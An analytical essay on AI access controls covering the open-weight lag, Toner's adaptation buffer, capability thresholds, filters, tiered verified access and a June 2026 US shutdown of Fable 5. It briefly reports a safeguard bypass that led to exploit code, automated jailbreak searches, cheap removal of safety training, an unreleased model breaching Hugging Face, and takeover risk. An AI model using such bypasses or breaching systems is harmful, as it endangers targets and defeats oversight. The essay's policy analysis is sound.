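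A month earlier, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were closing the gap so fast that restricting the best hacking models no longer mattered. The July results suggest that this was an overstatement. They better fit an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But three months after the July test, another open-weight model was attacking Firefox for $1,000, so the protection from restricting the best models did not last long. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the published repairs gave GLM-5.3 a strong hint about where each flaw was.

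All these measurements start from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that shares such a model with software firms and hospitals before releasing it gives them extra time that the lag doesn't include.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most advanced at the time. A fixed-capability target covers every model that can do a particular thing, such as help a beginner make smallpox. Frontier models stay fairly easy to find because each new one needs an enormous number of chips. Models with a given capability get harder to control every year because more people can afford them.

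In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner imagines what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent ban on access to dangerous AI capabilities would likewise become both more intrusive and less effective.

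Some people reply that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner partly agrees. A new model can find a software flaw before an older one does. It can also help design a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others.

Her alternative is to prepare defenses during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. In that period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Delaying the release of weights gives defenders more time. So does better forecasting, for example through uplift studies, because they can start before the capability arrives.

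Suppose a capability spreads B months after it first appears, forecasters see it coming F months before that, and a defence takes L months to build. If work begins as soon as the forecast arrives, the defence is ready in time only if

L ≤ B + F.

If a capability stays restricted for six months, work on a defence that takes two years has to begin 18 months before any model has the capability. Defenders therefore have to forecast the capability 18 months ahead, and each extra month of restriction shortens that forecast by a month.

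### Has the buffer been as long as she expected?

Toner wrote in 2025 that open equivalents of leading models arrived after "months or years". She also thought that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. The 2026 measurements are all at the short end of her range. The lags in the table are all under a year, and Epoch AI found a lag of a year or less for consumer graphics cards.

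The evidence doesn't clearly show that the lag keeps shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general capabilities at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. A single release can move these figures by several weeks, so small changes are weak evidence of a trend.

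There is no comparable measurement for biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other capabilities, but a rough estimate is possible. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and OpenAI first applied its "High" label for biology that July. By June 2026, people could download GLM-5.2, whose general ability in CAISI's tests matched a model from December 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models tested for comparison. If skill in biology keeps pace with general ability, the buffer ended after less than a year.

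### The case for keeping capabilities from spreading

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they restrict the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. They argue that even rival countries share an interest in this, since terrorists threaten all of them.

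One proposal for restricting AI capabilities combines three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced chips by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and adding features that reveal a chip's location. Developers would protect model weights from hackers and their own staff. They would also build safeguards that detect and refuse harmful requests, like the checks suppliers make on orders for synthetic DNA.

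The open-weight lag is a weaker objection to this plan than it looks, because it mostly reflects what a few companies choose to publish. No terrorist group has trained a model like Kimi K3. If the companies able to train such models all kept the weights private and secure, a small group would have to wait until it could afford to train its own. If a leading model costs $500 million to train and the cost of matching it falls fourfold a year, that cost would take about four and a half years to reach $1 million. Even if it fell 13-fold a year, a rate for running models rather than training them, it would take nearly two and a half years. Either delay would be much longer than today's lag.

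Delaying the spread of a capability requires every capable developer to cooperate, including Chinese companies that compete by giving their models away. A single release or theft ends the delay for that level of capability, and chip export controls can't reverse it. Toner points out that these controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, though they can limit who can build the giant clusters that train leading models.

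### The case for resilience first

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object that a plan like this depends on one barrier. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it will have prepared few other defenses.

They also set out what makes a government measure "extraordinary" and therefore in need of stronger justification. Such a measure acts on harms that people expect but have not yet seen. It restricts people who would not commit the harm themselves, such as software developers. It also bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. Permanent control of model weights could easily do all three.

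Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of the alternative comes from software security. Programs that search automatically for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers use these tools, but defenders have gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the tools' development. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, as in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

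The example is less useful for biology, because we can't update human bodies like software. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead try to stop a biological attack at its later steps, by screening synthetic DNA better and tracking dangerous materials more closely.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues divide this kind of preparation into three parts. A society can avoid harmful uses by making them harder or less attractive, defend itself so that an attempt does less damage, and remedy the harm that still occurs. For ransomware attacks on hospitals, police could make ransoms harder to collect, hospitals could install security updates, and backups could restore encrypted records. These measures work equally well whether the attacker has downloaded a model or uses a hosted service.

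### Vaccines, patches and hospital computers

The most serious problem with putting resilience first is that many defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, and the previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccine 11 months later, and it took another year to give about half the world's population a full course. Work on a specific vaccine also can't begin until someone has identified the virus, so a buffer before the attack is better used to stockpile masks, build factories that can switch to a new vaccine, and develop drugs that work against many viruses, though those projects also take years.

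Software companies can write a fix within days, but publishing it can help attackers, as the Firefox test showed. Users then remain exposed until they install the update, and most of the British businesses surveyed had no policy of doing so promptly. People who repair systems are also in short supply. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious flaws in late October 2026 that strained emergency response teams. Lambert takes the extra effort as a sign that the system is working, which may be right, but overworked teams will struggle more with a second wave.

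Hospitals are slower still. WannaCry hit Britain's National Health Service in May 2017, mostly through computers running Windows 7. Two years later, about a million of the service's 1.4 million computers still ran Windows 7. Upgrading is difficult because some scanners and laboratory machines work only with old software, and a hospital can't close while engineers replace them. Even after a very public disaster, the service needed several times the length of today's buffer to make a fairly basic improvement.

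These delays are a good argument for restricting access temporarily, but a delay has limited value if nobody uses it to build defences. Suppose the spread of some capability adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, the Centre for the Governance of AI's figure for its epidemic example. A six-month delay prevents about 6,000 expected deaths in total, while a defence that halves the risk prevents 6,000 every year. If the defence takes two years to build and work starts when the capability first appears, a six-month delay leaves 18 months in which the capability is spreading and the defence isn't ready. Extending the delay to two years closes that gap, but extending it further adds less, because the defence already prevents half the harm.

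Governments may not use the time a restriction gives them to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and that the American government has a poor record of organising both. Ordering a handful of AI companies to restrict a capability is much easier. This difficulty weakens their case for relying on resilience, but it also means that a temporary restriction could become permanent because nobody did the work that would have let it end.

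The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run. Toner supports temporarily holding back open releases of new capabilities, and she finds that many people who call for nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues want a more lasting restriction. The 2026 evidence favours a temporary delay combined with urgent work on defences, since open-weight models have matched earlier restricted models within months but are still measurably behind the newest ones. The case for a longer restriction is strongest for biological capabilities, where a single successful attack could kill millions and defences take longest to build.

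### Where the argument stops

Toner doubts that her strategy would be enough if AI improved so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. A buffer can also end without warning, for example if someone discovers a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, because no company could then withdraw them.

She also limits her argument to misuse, excluding the danger that AI systems take control from humans. People have long experience of adapting to criminals and terrorists with better tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer offers little protection against a takeover because it begins when the first developer has a capability, and a system that escapes that developer's control could do its damage before anyone else has a copy.

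## Matching AI access controls to capability

Even a temporary restriction on an AI model blocks some people who would have done no harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives a way to weigh that loss against the harm a restriction prevents. Its "Misuse Chain" divides misuse into three stages, from gaining a capability to the response after the harm. Someone who intends harm usually needs something besides AI, such as the ingredients for a toxin or social media accounts that look genuine, so a control can target those things instead of the model.

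### Harm prevented and benefits lost

Access controls act early in the chain, before anyone knows what a user will do. They therefore block some good uses along with the bad ones, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They measure it with two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the percentage of the harm that a control prevents divided by the percentage of the benefit that it destroys. (One sentence in their paper turns this fraction upside down, but their formula has it this way round.) Multiplying the two ratios gives

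harm prevented ÷ benefit lost,

so a control is worth having if the result is above 1, leaving aside what it costs to run.

Suppose people use a model a million times for legitimate work worth $10 each time, and criminals use it 100 times, doing $10,000 of harm each time. The Value Ratio is 0.1. A filter that stops 90% of the misuse and 2% of the legitimate use has a Targetedness Ratio of 45, so the product of the two ratios is 4.5. The filter prevents $900,000 of harm and blocks $200,000 of benefit. If it stopped 10% of the legitimate use instead, the product would fall to 0.9 and the filter would do more harm than good.

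The result also depends on whether users can get the same help elsewhere. If nine in ten of the blocked criminals get it from an open-weight model, the original filter prevents only $90,000 of harm and scores 0.45. Legitimate users may be able to switch too, which reduces their loss, but then the filter has little effect, good or bad.

The tradeoff helps explain why Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting a capability mainly where the harm is severe, later measures are weak or the restriction can be narrow. Governments restrict access to nuclear weapons, for example, because there is little defence against them. It is hard to restrict only deceptive emails, because a request for one can look just like a request for marketing copy. Software that designs drugs probably does more good than harm, but it could also design toxins harmful enough to justify a precise control. Anderljung and Hazell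 suggest hosting such software and withholding the most toxic results from anyone without approval.

### Five questions about a capability

The controls on guns, drones, encryption, uranium and pathogens suggest five questions to ask about an AI capability:

1. How much harm can one incident do?
2. How many people are likely to be able to use the capability from start to finish?
3. Which chokepoints remain outside the AI model, as enriched uranium does for someone who knows how a bomb works?
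4. Can anyone undo the release? DJI could change its drones with an update, but nobody could recall PGP.
5. How quickly can defenders respond?

The table gives rough answers for three capabilities.

| | Cloning a voice | Finding common software flaws | Helping a novice make a known pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per incident | One person's savings | Usually one organisation, occasionally thousands | A few deaths to a pandemic |
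| Likely holders | Anyone with a computer | Anyone with a recent open-weight model | Few, because laboratory work is still hard |
| Remaining chokepoints | The bank transfer | The target's other defences | Synthetic DNA, samples and equipment |
| Can anyone undo the release? | No | No | Only while the model is hosted |
| Speed of defence | Hours, if the bank holds the payment | Days to write a repair, sometimes years to install it | About a year or more for a vaccine |

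Voice cloning calls for controls at banks, since restricting the software would come too late. AI help with pathogens calls for early restrictions on the model as well as checks on DNA orders, because a single failure could cause enormous harm and the defences are slow. The ability to find common software flaws falls between these two cases, but it has already spread and defenders need it too.

When the answers are uncertain, a developer has reason to start with narrow access because that choice is easier to reverse. It can open a restricted model to more people later, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Waiting can delay defences, though, if the people kept out include those who would have built them.

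### Testing against a threshold

A developer can't match controls to a capability until it knows what its model can do. The largest companies therefore test new models against capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets safeguards for two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, both of which the company used in testing Mythos 5.1. Once a model can help novices with known weapons, Anthropic applies filters, exempts trusted users from some of them, pays outsiders to find ways around them and guards the model's weights against theft. The second threshold covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, who may number only in the hundreds. Other thresholds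 cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. That is a reasonable point about total risk, but under the revised policy, crossing a threshold may commit Anthropic to less than it believes safety requires.

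OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. It requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. Models can approach these levels quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on one hacking exercise rose from 27% with an August 2025 model to 76% with a November model.

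OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability as High in mid-2026, but in August it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a model as able to find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Two days later the company released Astra to the public with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Even the highest threshold therefore triggers safeguards rather than a ban, and the public has to rely on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI was rewriting the framework behind these ratings that summer, after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging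 Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has thresholds that trigger stronger security and limits on release (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Google DeepMind calls these thresholds critical capability levels, and in September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation.

### Filters for everyone

A model that crosses a threshold can still be useful to the public for other work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Fable and the restricted Mythos are the same underlying model with different filters. The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers.

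Anthropic described how its classifiers sort hacking requests into four groups when it redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026. The classifiers aim to block all "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. They also block "high-risk dual use", such as breaking into a system to test it, because the same work can be legitimate or criminal depending on who authorised it. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers allow much of this work but block a large fraction as a safety margin. They are meant to allow "benign" work such as debugging.

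Fable 5 passes blocked hacking requests to a weaker model, as it does with biology questions. Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* gives the example of a student who asks for help finding flaws in software and gets an answer from Opus 4.8. A mistaken refusal therefore does less harm, except to someone who needs the stronger model.

OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6 can pause a response while a larger model reads the whole conversation and decides whether to release the response, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on Nvidia's A100 chip, to run automated attacks against its own safeguards. The attacks mainly searched for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards in many situations.

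Providers can learn more from an account's history than from one request. Suppose a filter flags 5% of an ordinary programmer's requests and 80% of an attacker's. After one flag, the provider knows little. But if the flags are independent, the attacker will almost certainly get ten or more in 20 requests, while the programmer has about a 1 in 90 million chance of getting that many.

An attacker can avoid this by spreading requests over many accounts, so identity checks help by making extra accounts harder to get. Requests from a professional who tests clients' defences look like an attacker's, so the provider has to find out who the professional is and whether they have permission.

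### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals into three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Approved users get Mythos and other models with some filters relaxed.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work allowed | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
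| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also provide evidence of its competence, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. All tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

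Applicants must also secure their accounts, because anyone who steals an approved user's password gets that user's access. Red Team Access requires staff background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, Anthropic suspends access for all its users until it is back within the limit. These rules are a sensible response to the illegal resellers who supplied some of the attackers in autumn 2026.

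A firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. In a "managed service", its staff run the model and give the client only the finished work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a client send requests to the model directly, since the client could then do things that Anthropic had approved only the firm to do.

OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes both companies as moving towards the same strategy of selling a filtered model to everyone and choosing which defenders get more access.

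### Monitoring, withdrawal and the release of weights

Providers also monitor approved users, because approval can't reveal a plan someone keeps secret, as the anthrax case showed. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw an organisation's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

All these controls depend on hosting, so a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot enforce them on downloaded copies. Removing a downloaded model's safeguards can also be cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. Others can then combine the altered model with new tools and publish the result without anyone having to test it.

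The decision to release a model's weights, unlike the decision to host it, should depend on what the model can do after a skilled person has spent money trying to make it dangerous. If the altered model would add little to what people can already download, and the worst incident would be modest, the benefits of open weights should usually be enough to justify release. If the altered model could give a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen, good behaviour in ordinary testing does not justify release.

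### A proposal for sorting whole models

Toh and Jain propose extending tiered access to all AI systems. Tier 1, for learning, would consist of deliberately limited models with open weights that people could use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that became stricter with capability. Tier 3, for the most capable models, would be open only to vetted organisations. Every use would be recorded, and the weights would not be public.

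The proposed scheme assigns a system to the highest tier indicated by any of four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. An agent that can act for long periods on its own might therefore belong in Tier 3 even if its knowledge would put it in Tier 2. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would run the scheme.

Anthropic's tiers sort people and tasks, while the proposal's tiers sort models. Read literally, the proposal would put Fable in Tier 3 because of its capability, and ordinary people would lose a model they use for writing and programming because a few might use it for hacking. Filtering the risky requests has a much better Targetedness Ratio, as long as the filters work. The proposal is stronger on who should decide, because a company that sells access has an interest in setting its own thresholds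 high, and an independent body doesn't have that conflict.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Before June 2026, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that used it to repair important software. In early June it was adding about 150 organisations, which would bring the total to roughly 200. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the partners already using the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need safeguards that, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built.

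On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order on testing such models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. The order states that the section setting out these measures does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

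*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in May. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, after doubling the number of people working on its safeguards in the previous month. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company considered such a model too disruptive for public use. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

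At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

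The letter cited national security but didn't describe the specific concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

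On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the government had individually approved, according to The Next Web (2026), which called this the first such release by an American AI company. TechSpot cites a report that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI agreed to the government's request but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

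The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work with Anthropic had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

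### Was the shutdown justified?

The government had some reason to hurry. Three days after the launch, officials knew of one way past the safeguards and could not know how many others there were. A hosted model is also the easiest kind to restrict for a few days, since the provider can turn it back on. Most of the public evidence that the bypass was minor comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that it was.

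The restriction was still a poor choice. Nationality is a very weak predictor of whether someone will misuse a model. The order covered a security engineer in London and a foreign student in Boston, but an American criminal could keep using the model until Anthropic shut it off for everybody. If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers could get the same help from other models, so blocking this technique prevented almost no harm. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no leading company could release a new model, because no known safeguard stops every jailbreak.

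The episode also left companies unsure of the rules, because the June order had described a voluntary system but ten days later the government used export controls to impose a mandatory restriction. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A developer that can check nationality could obey a similar order without shutting out everyone, but it would have to collect more personal information in advance.

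### One capability at three levels

The right control on AI that finds software flaws depends on how capable the model is. At the lowest level, a model finds mistakes that other tools can already find, such as the decades-old type of database flaw behind the attack in Argentina. Attackers have open-weight models that can do this, so a restriction would mostly slow people trying to repair their own code. General access fits best, with no identity check for ordinary defensive work. Releasing the model's weights also adds little danger if further training wouldn't make it much better at hacking. Quick repairs and good basic security are more useful controls.

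At the middle level, a model finds flaws that other widely available models miss and can turn them into working attacks. Each answer may give a criminal something new, but defenders also gain the most from a model at this level. Verified access is appropriate because a request doesn't show whether the user has permission to test the system. The public can use the same model with those abilities filtered out. The developer should keep the weights private at first, since the defenders' advantage lasts only while attackers lack an equivalent model.

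A model at the highest level, roughly OpenAI's Critical, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction. One user could attack thousands of organisations at once, so a single incident could do more harm than NotPetya. Maintainers of widely used software should get the model first, so they have time to make repairs before a broader release. Small user limits, strict account security, close monitoring and strong protection of the weights are all justified here. A public version makes sense only if outside testers with plenty of time can't find a jailbreak that restores the full capability.

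The level assigned to a given ability can change over time. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily they can be found. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software for recording computer activity. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

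Restrictions on AI help with hacking should have review dates. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by months, so a yearly review could leave defenders restricted long after attackers could get similar help from open-weight models. The same schedule would be less suitable for restrictions on help with pathogens. An attacker may eventually get that help from another model, but people would still be vulnerable to the virus.

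### What access controls cost

When very few requests are malicious, even an accurate filter refuses mostly legitimate ones. Suppose a model gets a million security questions a day, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' questions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest blocks 99 malicious questions and about 50,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 500 for every malicious one. That might be acceptable if each malicious question could lead to a disaster, but not if most would lead to a small theft. Verified access reduces mistaken refusals by exempting many of the professionals the filter would wrongly block.

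Users also lose privacy. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and acknowledged that the change hurt it with customers. A hospital or law firm may not be able to share its data on those terms. In security work, stored conversations may also describe flaws that the user hasn't fixed yet, which would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic is developing a system that runs its automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, which would reduce the danger without ending the monitoring.

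Verification favours established organisations in rich countries. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A rural hospital with no security staff may qualify for Defense Access but have nobody to use it. Managed services and products with the capability built in are more promising for such organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes work with suppliers to put Mythos into tools that defenders already use, along with $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. But a foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access still depends on a review involving the American government.

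These decisions give a few companies considerable power. A security firm with access to the best model can find flaws that its rivals miss, so Anthropic and OpenAI now influence which firms succeed. They could also deny access to a competitor or a critic and cite safety as the reason. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of the limits on Fable 5 who argues that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity". That argument seems too strong for the most dangerous capabilities, but it is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow and let outside researchers examine the models.

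Letting a government decide would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but the government could favour companies it likes or keep useful tools from other countries. The June order had some of the faults that the Ninth Circuit found in the old encryption rules, because officials acted with wide discretion and gave no detailed reasons. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process could let officials suspend a model at once in an emergency, but require written reasons within a few days and allow the developer to appeal to a court. The government could still have stopped access to Fable on the night of 12 June, but it would have had to justify keeping the controls in place for 18 days.
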